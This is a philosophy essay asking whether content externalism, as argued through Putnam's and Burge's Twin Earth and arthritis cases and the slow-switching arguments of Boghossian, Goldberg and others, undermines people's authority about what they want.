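# Does Externalism About Mental Content Undermine People's Authority About What They Want?

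## How what a person wants can depend on the world around them

Content externalism is the view that what a person's thoughts and desires are about depends partly on their physical and social surroundings. On this view, two people could be identical internally and still think or want different things. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s and early 1980s. Externalism is now the more popular side of the debate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*.

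First-person authority means that when someone sincerely says what they want, other people presume they are right. Nobody else's statements about that person's wants get the same presumption. Externalism makes this presumption look odd. People can say what they want without investigating their surroundings, but if what they want depends on outside facts they have never checked, it is hard to see how they could know it that way.

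Most of the literature discusses this problem in terms of beliefs and tends to list desires alongside them. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, for example, Frances Egan uses beliefs and desires as her examples of the attitudes that Burge's conclusion covers. But desires relate to the world differently from beliefs, so the argument needs to be worked through again for desires.

### Attitude, content and satisfaction

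Someone can believe that it will rain, fear that it will rain, or want it to rain. The attitude differs in each case, but the content, that it will rain, is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* calls the attitude a "psychological type" and frames the dispute as whether having a state of a given type and content depends only on the person's intrinsic properties, which are those that don't depend on their surroundings. Internalists about a given state say it does, and externalists say it doesn't.

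The content of a desire determines what would fulfil it (its satisfaction condition), just as the content of a belief determines what would make it true. David Chalmers gives an example of each in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021): the belief that Biden is president is true if and only if Biden is president, and the desire that the pandemic be over is satisfied if and only if the pandemic is over. The sentence "I want a glass of water" has no "that" clause, but it means that the speaker wants it to be the case that they have a glass of water.

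Beliefs and desires also differ in where the fault lies when mind and world don't match. On John Searle's account, which Kissine sets out, the fault lies with the believer when a belief is false, because the believer's mind failed to fit the world, but with the world when a desire is unfulfilled. A desire is satisfied if the desired thing comes about, whatever caused it. Satisfaction in this sense doesn't require feeling satisfied, and a person can feel satisfied without it. For example, someone who wants real coffee and gets a good decaf may be content even though the desire is unfulfilled.

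### Two thirsty men

The argument for externalism was first about the meaning of words. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that matches Earth in nearly every detail. Its lakes and seas hold a liquid that tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different, complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The locals call it "water". Putnam then considers the two planets in about 1750, when nobody on either one knew the relevant chemistry. A typical English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have exactly the same feelings and inner monologue. Yet the Earth speaker's word "water" refers to H2O, while his double's refers to XYZ.

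In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) extended the argument from words to attitudes. In his example, Adam, on Earth, says that he hopes there is some water within twenty miles, and his double on Twin Earth says the same words. Burge concludes that the two men hope for different things. The case applies to wants with little change, since wants are closely related to hopes. Suppose both men are thirsty and say "I want a glass of water."

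1. Adam and Twin Adam are alike in everything inside them: sensations, dispositions to act, the words that run through their heads.
2. Adam's word "water" refers to H2O. Twin Adam's refers to XYZ.
3. Content determines reference. If two words have the same content, they refer to the same things.
4. So the two men's words have different contents.
5. Each man's words, sincerely spoken, give the content of his desire. Adam wants a glass of water, and Twin Adam wants a glass of what Burge calls "twater".
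6. Since the two men match on the inside and want different things, what is inside them does not settle what they want.

The argument that the twins want different things relies heavily on the assumption that content determines reference. Putnam (1973) lists this as one of two traditional assumptions about meaning. The other is that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state. Putnam argues that nothing satisfies both assumptions, and he gives up the one about psychological states. Someone who instead gave up the link between content and reference could say that the twins want the same thing, but that different stuff fulfills that want where each of them lives.

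Burge argues that the twins' desires differ in content. The alternative is that they share a content and differ only in what it applies to, as when two people in different rooms each say "I want to sit here." The two want the same thing in one sense, though different chairs would do. "Here" is an indexical, a word whose reference shifts with the context of use, and Putnam held that words like "water" have a hidden indexical element: water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here. Burge replies that the reference of "water" in English does not shift from place to place. An English speaker who had just stepped off a spaceship onto Twin Earth and asked for water would still be asking for H2O. He adds that "water" in "Adam hopes that there is some water nearby" captures how Adam thinks of the stuff. Replacing it with "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the face of the earth"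 picks out the same liquid but changes what the sentence attributes to Adam. On Burge's view, Putnam should have concluded that the doubles' thoughts differ, but Putnam had described them as alike.

The water example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not be duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which the locals call "aluminium", and only an expert could tell the two metals apart. If a shopper on each planet says they want an "aluminium" pan, the two want different metals. *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a case that needs no second planet. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who cannot tell the two greens apart by sight or taste may both ask for chicory in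 their salad but want different leaves.

Desires raise a problem for the argument that beliefs do not. Suppose someone gives Adam a glass of XYZ, and it quenches his thirst. If he believes he has drunk water, it is easy to accept the externalist's conclusion that his belief is false. It is harder to accept that his desire went unfulfilled, because he seems to have got what he wanted. The externalist's best answer is that Adam had more than one desire. He wanted something to quench his thirst, a desire that he shares with his twin and that XYZ fulfils, and he also wanted water. The Twin Earth case therefore shows a difference between the two men's desires only when they want a specific kind of thing, rather than anything that serves the same purpose. This is a real restriction when someone wants a drink, but it matters much less when they want a gold ring or a particular drug, because a perfect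 imitation would not do.

### Wanting one's arthritis treated

Chemistry is only one source of the dependence. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has had arthritis in his wrists, fingers and ankles for years and holds many true beliefs about it. He also comes to believe, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor he fears this. The doctor replies that arthritis cannot spread to the thigh because it is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

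Burge's example concerns beliefs and a fear, but it can be adapted to a wish. Suppose the patient says, "I want all my arthritis treated." The argument has three steps. In the first, the patient lives in a community like ours, where doctors use "arthritis" only for a condition of the joints and dictionaries define it that way. Despite his mistake, his wish is about arthritis, and a doctor who treats every inflamed joint but not his thigh has fulfilled it.

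The second step keeps the patient's entire physical history since birth the same, along with his pains and the words he hears and says. It changes only his community, where doctors, lexicographers and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

The third step is to conclude that the patient in the second community has no beliefs or wishes about arthritis. Nobody there uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it and no other way of having picked up the idea. Instead, he wants all of some broader condition treated (call it tharthritis), so a doctor who leaves the thigh alone has not done what he wants. He has the same aches and says the same sentence in both communities, but different treatments would fulfil his wish in each.

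The two patients differ because each defers to the competent speakers around him, letting his word mean what they mean by it. This is why Burge's patient accepts the correction instead of insisting on a private usage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, this case and the water case both start from the fact that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature, and both then change the surroundings in a way the thinker cannot detect. Because deference is so common, the conclusion applies well beyond chemicals and diseases. Burge makes similar arguments about sofas and contracts, which are things people want.

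As in the water example, the patient in the first community has more than one desire. He surely wants his thigh to stop hurting, and that desire doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "arthritis". Whether someone who only partly understands arthritis can want it treated at all is a separate question. Critics such as Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal think that he has some other concept, which he wrongly associates with the word, and that he has the same concept in both communities.

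### Narrow content

Those critics are strict internalists, who hold that none of the examples shows that any content depends on the environment. More conciliatory critics accept that ordinary content depends on the environment, but add a second kind that does not, called narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines it as content that a person's intrinsic properties completely determine, so any exact duplicate of that person must share it. Content that depends on the environment is called wide, or broad.

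One reason for believing in narrow content is the way we explain action. Adam and Twin Adam both turn on the tap. It would be strange if the explanation had to mention H2O for Adam and XYZ for Twin Adam, since neither man has heard of either substance and both would do the same in the same place. Jerry Fodor used this point to argue for narrow content in 1987, though he later abandoned the idea that psychology needs it. Burge replies to such arguments that what happens inside a person can cause action even if we classify it by its relations to a normal environment, much as we classify a heart by what it normally pumps.

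The most developed account of narrow content is two-dimensional. Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, distinguishes two ways of evaluating a thought against a possible world. One can consider that world as actual and ask whether the thought is true if one's own world turns out to be like it. This gives what he calls the thought's epistemic content. Or one can hold the real world fixed, consider the other world as counterfactual, and ask whether the thought would have been true there. This gives its subjunctive content. For epistemic content, the possible world needs a "centre", a marked individual and time, because a thinker must also suppose which person in that world they are.

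Chalmers defines these notions for beliefs and other states that aim to represent the world. Desires do not aim to represent the world, but we can describe them with a "that" clause and evaluate the clause in the same two ways. For the clause "I have a glass of water", we can vary both the liquid in the lakes around the person and the liquid in the glass.

| | H2O in the glass | XYZ in the glass |
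|---|---|---|
| H2O in the lakes | fulfilled | unfulfilled |
| XYZ in the lakes | unfulfilled | fulfilled |

The whole table, read as four ways the person's own world might turn out to be, gives the narrow content of the desire, at least for these possibilities. Adam and Twin Adam share this content, which amounts roughly to wanting a glass of the clear, drinkable liquid found in the lakes around here. Fixing the row gives the wide content. Adam's lakes in fact hold H2O, so only the top row applies to him, even when he considers what would have fulfilled his desire had the lakes held something else. The bottom row applies to Twin Adam.

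Chalmers treats the arthritis case the same way. He takes the patient's concept to be deferential, so in any world considered as actual, it picks out whatever the people around him call "arthritis". On that reading, both patients want treatment for all of whatever the people around them call "arthritis", and they differ only in which condition that turns out to be.

If narrow content is what matters when people say what they want, externalism threatens their authority less. Adam doesn't know which row he is in, but that is ignorance about lakes, which nobody supposed he could settle by introspection. He would need to know the table to know his own mind, and no hidden fact about his surroundings could change the table. Brian Loar argued for narrow content in 1988 partly on the grounds that people seem able to tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, and that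 wide content does not allow this.

This does not fully secure people's authority about what they want. A person's blood sugar is also internal to them, yet they cannot know it by reflection, so a further argument has to show that they know their narrow contents. The table alone also does not settle which glass to fetch. To fulfil Adam's desire, anyone, including Adam, has to know what is in his lakes.

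Some philosophers doubt that narrow content is useful, including Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne in *Narrow Content* (2018). Suppose that two duplicates in the same world each think "I am in room 250", but only one of them is. Their thoughts must have the same narrow content, yet one is true and the other false. A defender of narrow content has to say that this content is true or false only relative to a person, and other examples make it relative to a time as well. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that, to keep getting the truth values right, the defender has to make content relative to things it should not be relative to. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks that their case against internalism is stronger in a more traditional framework, but that it does not defeat an appealing internalist picture. The dispute remains open, so it is safer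 to ask what happens to people's authority about what they want if the content that matters is wide.

### What authority claims

Very few philosophers now think that people are infallible about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate is wrong about her own attitude and also fails to notice the trust she does have, so she is neither infallible nor all-knowing about herself.

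People's knowledge of their own desires is, if anything, a little less secure than their knowledge of their own beliefs. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants a cup of coffee, though she has already had her coffee and now wants a biscuit. Jim could be wrong about the tea too. If he announced that he wanted to run the company, or to stay single for ever, people might well wonder whether he really did. Even so, his colleagues would treat his word about the tea as close to unimpeachable, and his word about Pam as a guess.

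Byrne separates two claims that the phrase "privileged access" used to cover. In his usage, people have privileged access to their own mental states if their beliefs about them are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. They have peculiar access if they can learn about their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. Jim can find out that he wants tea while sitting quietly in his cubicle, but to learn what Pam wants he has to ask her or watch her. Someone can have one kind of access without the other. People can tell that they are anxious or depressed in a way that others can't, yet they are often not much better at it than a friend would be. Someone could also be the best judge of their own wants without any special method, just because they are always there to observe themselves.

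Philosophers disagree about where the authority comes from. Some, following a view often attributed to Wittgenstein, regard it as a social rule, so that someone who answers "I want tea" with "no, you don't" has ordinarily misunderstood how such talk works. Byrne thinks that politeness and convention have little to do with it, and that Jim earns his authority by drinking the tea and being visibly satisfied. But Twin Adam, given H2O, would drink it and be just as visibly satisfied, though on the externalist account it is not what he wants. Such behaviour can confirm that he wanted a drink, but not the part of the content that depends on what is in his lakes.

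### The two theses

The problem, stated for desires, is that two claims with a good deal to be said for each of them seem unable to be true together:

- **Externalism about desire:** what a person wants depends partly on their physical or social environment.
- **Armchair knowledge of desire:** a person can know what they want without investigating that environment.

Compatibilists think that externalism is consistent with people's authority about what they want, and incompatibilists think that the two conflict. Externalism conflicts with this authority only if there is some further link between what a desire depends on and what a person must know in order to know what they want.

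In 1991, Michael McKinsey introduced an incompatibilist argument based on what a person could deduce. Suppose Adam can know by reflection alone that he wants a glass of water. Suppose he can also know, by thinking through the Twin Earth story, that nobody could want water unless their environment met some condition, such as containing water or other people who have the concept of it. He could then deduce that the condition holds. But it is absurd that he could discover a fact about the outside world without looking.

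Compatibilists have replied that reflection does not reveal any such condition. Burge allows that a solitary thinker in a world without water might acquire the concept of water by theorising about H2O, and there may be other ways to acquire it that nobody has thought of. Others grant Adam both premises but deny that his grounds for them also justify the conclusion, because he already takes the conclusion for granted when he starts the argument.

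Even if McKinsey's argument worked, it would undermine only one of Byrne's two kinds of access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a later book of Byrne's, notes that Adam would lose his special way of knowing what he wants but might still be better placed than anyone else to know it. The other main incompatibilist argument challenges the knowledge more directly. In it, a person is moved from one planet to the other without noticing and stays there until what they want has changed.

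## The slow-switching argument that people cannot tell what they want

Burge told the switching story in 1988 while defending people's authority about their own thoughts. The original Twin Earth case compares two men, but this one follows a single man between planets. Suppose government agents carry Adam to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes in what looks like his own bedroom and goes on with his life. On the first morning he points to a glass of XYZ and says "That's water", which is false, because his word still refers to H2O. If he says "I want a glass of water", nothing on the planet will fulfil his desire. But he stays for years, drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who call it "water". Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, gives the usual externalist view that he eventually acquires the local concept, so that "That's water" becomes true. By the same reasoning,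 a glass of XYZ now fulfils the desire he expresses with "I want a glass of water", although he hasn't noticed any change.

The switch is slow because Adam has to stay long enough for his concepts to change. In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix calls it a quick switch if he leaves before that happens and goes on thinking about H2O throughout. It is unclear how long the change takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes Jane Heal's observation that if someone asked Adam in the first few days what he meant by "water", he would point to a mixture of old and new samples, such as what he bathed in last week and what is in his glass now. Heal suggests that the switch happens as samples from the new place replace the old ones as the standard for what counts as "water".

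In Burge's version, the person travels back and forth several times. Gallegos (2015) points out in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible* that Burge accepted that this person could not compare the two situations and tell when his thoughts had changed. But Burge denied that this kept the person from knowing what he was thinking. A year later, Paul Boghossian (1989) used the same story in *Content and Self-Knowledge* to argue that, if externalism is true, this does keep the person from knowing what he is thinking.

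### An American who wants endive

Peter Ludlow pointed out in 1995 that something similar can happen to people who move between Britain and America. His example was the words "chicory" and "endive", which swap meanings between the two countries. In American shops, endive is usually a small, pale, tightly packed head with a pointed tip, which the British call chicory. British endive is a loose head of frilly leaves, which Americans often call chicory. The two greens are easier to confuse when chopped in a salad, so the example works best with someone who has only ever eaten them that way.

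Suppose Ruth, an American, grew up eating endive in mixed salads and never learned what the plant looks like. She settles in Britain and keeps saying "I want endive". When she first arrives, she wants the pale leaf that Americans call endive. A waiter who brings her the curly leaf has correctly understood her words as British English, but he hasn't brought her what she wants. Many years later, after buying, eating and discussing endive with British people, she means what they mean by the word, and she now wants the curly leaf. If anyone asked, she would say she had wanted the same thing all along.

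As with Adam's thirst, the switch makes no difference when Ruth just wants something bitter to go with walnuts, since either leaf will do.

### Counterfeit coins

There is a quick way to argue that Ruth doesn't know what she wants. To know that she wants the curly leaf, she would have to know that she doesn't want the pale one instead. Which one she wants depends on how the people around her use a word, and she can't find that out by introspection. So she can't know by introspection what she wants.

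Boghossian considers an argument of this form about thoughts and rejects it because it demands too much. Someone can know by looking that the coin in their hand is a dime without first checking the area for counterfeit money or being able to tell a dime from every imaginable fake. They only have to exclude the relevant alternatives, the possibilities that matter in their circumstances, and a possibility isn't relevant just because it is conceivable. Most people don't have to exclude the possibility that they are thinking about XYZ, because there is no XYZ near them.

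In the switching story, an alternative that could normally be ignored becomes relevant. If there is a lot of counterfeit money around, someone holding a real dime doesn't know that it is a dime unless they can rule out that it is fake. This holds even if they have never heard about the counterfeits, because whether a possibility is relevant depends on a person's actual situation, not on what occurs to them. Boghossian adds that it would hold even for someone who lacked the concept of counterfeit money and so couldn't consider the possibility. Similarly, Ruth has never heard that the British use "endive" differently, but the other leaf is a relevant alternative for her because she has lived among both groups of speakers.

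Boghossian's own example was a thought about arthritis, and Gallegos rewords it for someone who wants water. For Ruth, after many years in Britain, the argument goes as follows:

1. If externalism is true, Ruth's move has changed what she wants when she says "I want endive". It used to be the pale leaf, and now it is the curly leaf.
2. Ruth hasn't noticed any change, and the two desires seem exactly alike to her.
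3. Because she has lived among both groups of speakers, the possibility that she wants the pale leaf is a relevant alternative.
4. To know what she wants, she must be able to exclude every relevant alternative.
5. She can exclude this one only by finding out how the people around her use "endive" and whether she has lived among them for long enough.
6. So she doesn't know what she wants unless she investigates her surroundings.

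"Pale leaf" and "curly leaf" are only labels to keep the two desires apart. Ruth herself would say "endive" both times.

Boghossian says the fifth premise needs only the claim that nobody can tell how a thing is related to other things just by inspecting it. It doesn't need the stronger claim that people can't know something unless they also know what makes it so. That claim is false, since anyone can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged. The weaker claim holds even for a dime's value, which depends on social and economic institutions. People can see that value at a glance only because the coin has "ten cents" stamped on it. Boghossian imagines a currency in which all the coins look the same and a coin's value depends on which mint produced it. Nobody could tell what one of those coins was worth by looking at it. If externalism is true, Ruth's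 desires are like those coins, since nothing about them as she experiences them shows which leaf they are for.

Boghossian doesn't think retreating to narrow content would help. He thought the only available account identified a thought's narrow content with its causal role, the way it interacts with perceptions, behaviour and other thoughts. People can't observe a causal role by inspecting a thought at a single moment. This problem would affect everyone, even people who had never been switched, because the possibility that one is thinking about gin instead of water is always relevant. Chalmers's two-dimensional account came later and doesn't define narrow content by causal role, so Boghossian's objection doesn't apply to it directly.

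Boghossian called the result a paradox, because premises that seem acceptable lead to a conclusion no one can accept. He admitted that he couldn't see how to resolve it, but he did not conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds.

### Whether the old concept survives

In Boghossian's version, each move replaces the traveller's old concept with a new one. He chooses this for simplicity, and says it would be more interesting if the traveller kept the old concept and gained a second one, expressed by the same word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these outcomes conceptual replacement and conceptual addition. It treats replacement as the default reading, though Burge came to favour addition.

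Gibbons favours addition too, because it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept but hard to see how it could take one away. He compares the traveller to a man who has two similar-looking cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family, and thinks they are the same person. At dinner with his mother's relatives, the man remembers one cousin dancing at a wedding and says that Vinnie can dance. Later, with his father's relatives, he remembers the other cousin dancing at a party and says the same thing. Gibbons thinks the two remarks are about different cousins, even though the man has mixed them up, because each remark came from a memory of a different cousin.

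The same can happen with desires. Suppose Ruth enjoys a salad at a British friend's house and says a week later, "I want endive." She wants the curly leaf. Then she remembers a salad her grandmother used to make in Ohio, and says "I want endive" because she would like to eat that salad again. If she has kept her old concept, she now wants the pale leaf. If the new concept has replaced it, she wants the curly leaf this time as well, and the salad she remembers wouldn't fulfil the desire that the memory gave her, which is hard to believe. A defender of replacement could say that she also wants whatever her grandmother used to serve, and that the pale leaf fulfils that desire. But addition describes the case more naturally.

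Addition makes it hard to say which concept Ruth is using on a given occasion. Boghossian saw that her location alone can't settle this, and her two concepts don't differ in how they feel or in what they lead her to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some tentative guidelines from Sanford Goldberg. By default, we should interpret a traveller's words by their present surroundings. This default may not apply if they have only just arrived, if their reasons for a belief make sense only in terms of the old surroundings, or if they mean to report a particular event that happened there. Goldberg devised these guidelines for statements and beliefs, but they also give sensible results for Ruth's desires. They imply that she wants the curly leaf when she is reading a British menu and the pale leaf when she is thinking of her grandmother's salad.

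The argument may also fail at its first step. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman finds it implausible that words for natural kinds switch at all, and thinks they more likely become general terms that apply in both places. If Ruth's word "endive" has broadened like this, either leaf will fulfil her desire, and she can't be mistaken about which one she wants because she doesn't want one in particular.

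The discrimination argument works whether Ruth's new concept replaces her old one or is added to it. Someone might object that if Ruth has lost her old concept, she can't consider the possibility that she wants the pale leaf, so she has nothing to exclude. Boghossian replies that the person who lacks the concept of counterfeit money can't consider the possibility that the coin is counterfeit, and still doesn't know that it is real. Anyone who remains unconvinced can suppose that Ruth has both concepts.

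### Fake barns and decoy ducks

Most people have not gone through a slow switch, and in 1992 Ted Warfield argued that this limits what the story can show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point with a stock example from the theory of knowledge. A driver in the countryside can ordinarily know that she is looking at a barn without ruling out that it is only a painted front, because there are usually no painted fronts around. In an area full of painted fronts, she can't know this just by looking, but nobody would conclude that people in ordinary countryside can't either. Similarly, an American who has never left Ohio and never mixed with British cooks can know that she wants endive without ruling out that she wants the other leaf.

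On this reply, Ruth does not know what she wants, but everyone else still can. If the reply is right, externalism is consistent with armchair knowledge of what one wants but doesn't guarantee it. Having that knowledge depends partly on where a person has lived and who they have talked to. They may not know which of these facts matter, so they could lose the knowledge without realising it.

Gibbons thinks that even the traveller knows. In his example, someone sees a real duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are so lifelike that she would have mistaken one for a duck, she is right by luck and doesn't know that this is a duck. But if they are crude enough that she would have recognised one as a decoy, she does know. She doesn't have to think about decoys or rule them out by reasoning. According to Gibbons, whether she knows depends on what she would have believed if the alternative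 had been true.

If Ruth had wanted the pale leaf, then on Gibbons's account she would have correctly believed that she did. A conscious desire causes a belief that one has it, and the belief takes its content from the desire, so the belief is always about whichever leaf the desire is for. Ruth is therefore right about what she wants, and not by accident. Gibbons offers this to explain how people know the contents of their attitudes, and says he has no similar account of how they know that a given attitude is a desire.

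The comparison with the ducks is imperfect because someone who would recognise a decoy can tell ducks and decoys apart, whereas Ruth can't tell her two desires apart. She would be right in either case only because her belief copies whatever desire she has. Those who think a reliable connection between a belief and the facts is enough for knowledge can accept this. Mulnix, an incompatibilist, argues that it won't satisfy those who think knowledge requires a justification available within the person's own mind. Ruth's inner state would be the same whichever leaf she wanted, so it can't justify her belief that she wants one and not the other. Whether Gibbons's reply succeeds therefore depends on a more general dispute about what knowledge requires.

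### How common switches are

Ludlow thinks many people are in Ruth's position, which would make Warfield's reply less reassuring. Groups within a country often use the same word differently, and people move between these groups without noticing. One of his examples is "pragmatism", which different circles of philosophers use for similar but distinct doctrines. A student who changes departments and keeps saying "I want to write about pragmatism" could end up wanting to write about a different doctrine.

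If such switches are common, they may be a problem even for people who have never gone through one. When counterfeit coins are widespread, a shopkeeper must be able to rule them out to know that a coin is real, even if every coin in the till is real. Jackman reports that Keith Butler used similar reasoning to argue that switches could undermine people's knowledge of thoughts that have never switched. On this view, even the American who has never left Ohio may not know by reflection alone that she wants the pale leaf.

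Butler also argued that switches needn't involve differences in how people use words. Suppose a brand of cola has slightly different ingredients in Europe and America, and a regular traveller has drunk both without noticing the difference. Butler thinks externalists have to say she has two concepts of cola. If so, when she says "I want a cola", she can't tell which of the two she wants. He thinks the same goes for beers, pizzas and flowers.

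Jackman disagrees with Butler about both kinds of example. An American in Britain might accept a British cook's correction about "chicory", but only because she doesn't realise that the two countries use the word differently. Her willingness to defer is therefore not enough to change what she means, and neither is simply living in Britain. Her meaning may change if she talks about chicory a great deal there and no longer does so in America, so Ruth's many years of shopping and conversation are essential to her case. Jackman thinks that a brand of cola is defined by the company that makes it, not by its ingredients. A rival's copy would not be that brand even if the recipe were identical, whereas the company's own European version is, even if its recipe differs. The traveller who wants that brand therefore wants the same thing on both continents.

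Slow switches may also be less common than Ludlow's examples suggest, because many moves between groups of speakers are brief, and on the usual view a brief move doesn't change content.

Unnoticed changes are not a reason to prefer internalism. Jackman argues that internalists have to accept even more of them. They typically say that Burge's patient had his own, broader concept of arthritis until his doctor corrected him. If so, his concept changed when he accepted the correction. But the patient thinks he was wrong about arthritis, not that his concept changed. People often accept corrections like this, and on the internalist view each one could change what they want without their noticing.

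Warfield replied to Ludlow in 1997 that even if switches happen regularly, externalism may still be compatible with armchair knowledge. Two claims are incompatible only if they could not both be true. There could be a world in which externalism is true and no one ever moves between groups that use words differently, and people there could know from the armchair what they want. Ludlow responded that it would be troubling enough if externalists couldn't have this knowledge in the actual world.

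Both points are correct. Warfield's point shows that the frequency of switches can't establish strict incompatibility. But someone who wonders whether she knows what she wants is asking about herself, and the possibility that she knows in some other world doesn't answer her question. She needs to know how often people's concepts actually change in this way, and neither side has provided more than a handful of examples.

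### Whether it depends on who is asking

Some compatibilists, including Jakob Hohwy, give a different account of when alternatives are relevant. These contextualists hold that how much evidence a person needs to count as knowing something varies with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. Looking is normally enough for them to know, but not in a conversation with a sceptic who asks how they can tell that they aren't dreaming. Contextualists can treat slow switching in the same way, and say that people at dinner count as knowing what they want even if they may not in a philosophy seminar about Twin Earth.

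This works well for people who have never switched, because the possibility is relevant to them only when the conversation raises it. It is less helpful for Ruth, since Boghossian's point about counterfeit coins was that facts about a person's surroundings can make an alternative relevant even if no one mentions it.

Goldberg raised another worry in 2006, that contextualists may concede too much. Many people share Descartes's conviction that they would still know what they were thinking even if a demon were deceiving them about the whole outside world. If merely raising the possibility of a switch can take this knowledge away, Descartes was wrong. Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, follows Goldberg in taking this knowledge to be the real target of the switching argument. On this reading, the argument is that externalists can't know their own thoughts in a way that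 would survive in a sceptical context.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parent responds that whether someone "knows what" they think depends on the purpose at hand. A person can know what they are thinking if the purpose is to give a sceptic one example of a judgment that is certainly true, but not if it is to tell a thought from its Twin Earth counterpart. The same distinction applies to desires. When a waiter asks Ruth whether she has decided, she knows that she wants endive. When a greengrocer holds up one head of each kind and asks which she would like, she may not know. But people usually say what they want in order to get it, and for this it often matters whether they can pick out the right thing. Parent's distinction therefore protects less of what we care about for desires than for thoughts.

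### Someone who knows about the switches

Boghossian's second argument relies on what the traveller can remember afterwards. Goldberg thinks incompatibilists don't need any premise about memory. His argument concerns a traveller who has found out about the switches.

Suppose that Ruth has moved between Britain and America several times. A friend tells her that the two countries use "endive" for different leaves and that what she means by the word has changed with her moves. Ruth doesn't know whether her latest stay has been long enough for it to change again. When she says "I want endive," she realises that this could mean she wants the pale leaf or the curly one, and she can't tell which by reflection alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg relies on the principle that a person doesn't know the content of what she says or believes if she recognises that it has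 more than one relevant interpretation and has nothing to decide between them. By this principle, Ruth doesn't know what she wants.

This argument avoids a common compatibilist defence. Compatibilists usually try to show that externalism still allows everyone to make correct and justified judgments about what they are currently thinking, and most incompatibilists have tried to deny this. Goldberg instead argues, in *Externalism and Authoritative Knowledge of Content* (2000), that a person might make such a judgment and still lack the knowledge in question. Contextualists can't easily dismiss the alternative as far-fetched, since Ruth has good reason to take it seriously.

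Anthony Brueckner replied that Ruth can still know that she wants endive, and that she lacks only comparative knowledge of content, the ability to tell whether two of her desires are for the same thing. Many compatibilists had already accepted that externalism takes away this ability. Goldberg answered that his principle applies only to people who recognise that both interpretations are relevant, and that anyone in that position must be able to exclude the wrong one. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

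Goldberg accepts that his argument applies only in special cases, so it doesn't show that externalism and armchair knowledge are incompatible in general. But if he is right about those cases, someone who knew what she wanted could lose that knowledge by learning a fact about her past.

Brueckner's reply is less satisfying for desires than for thoughts. Suppose Ruth is standing in a shop with both leaves in front of her. According to Brueckner, she knows that she wants endive, but this doesn't tell her which leaf to buy. If she decided she liked the look of the curly one, she would have a new desire for that leaf, and she would easily know what that desire was for. But she still wouldn't know which leaf she had wanted when she came in. Brueckner can say that she knew what she wanted and just couldn't match it to a leaf, while Goldberg would say that this inability means she didn't know.

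## The reply that judging one's own thought makes the judgment true

Brueckner's claim that Ruth can know she wants endive without knowing which leaf that is goes back to an idea in the 1988 paper where Burge told the switching story. When Adam judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he thinks that thought in the course of making the judgment, so he doesn't have to pick it out from others that look the same. Burge argued that incompatibilists treat a person's thoughts too much like coins, which their owner has to inspect and identify.

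### A judgment that contains the thought it reports

Burge's model was Descartes's observation that nobody can think "I am thinking" and be wrong. He extended it to thoughts with a particular content. For Adam, it works like this:

1. To judge "I am thinking that water is wet", Adam has to think that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgment.
2. The judgment claims only that he is thinking it.
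3. So Adam makes the judgment true by making it.
4. His surroundings help determine what the thought is about. Since the same thought occurs inside the judgment, they help determine what that part of the judgment is about in exactly the same way.
5. So the judgment can't attribute the wrong content to the thought, whatever his surroundings are like.

Philosophers call such a judgment self-verifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* compares it to writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without also writing "water is wet". Burge attributed the guarantee of truth to the phrase "with this very thought", which he included in the judgment. Parent objected in 2007 that this phrase ties the judgment only to itself, and that the guarantee comes from the fact that the judgment contains the thought it is about.

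The guarantee is narrow. "Thinking" here means only having the content in mind, so the judgment is true whether Adam believes that water is wet, doubts it or is just considering it. The judgment also has to be about what he is thinking at that moment, since he could be wrong about what he was thinking a second ago.

Within these limits, a slow switch doesn't affect whether the judgment is true. Before Adam leaves Earth, he judges that he is thinking that water is wet, and he is. After many years on Twin Earth, he uses the same words to judge that he is thinking that twater is wet, and he is right. No matter when his concept changes, it changes in the thought and in the judgment at the same time. Burge concludes that Adam is as justified after the switch as before it, and that he doesn't need to know he has moved.

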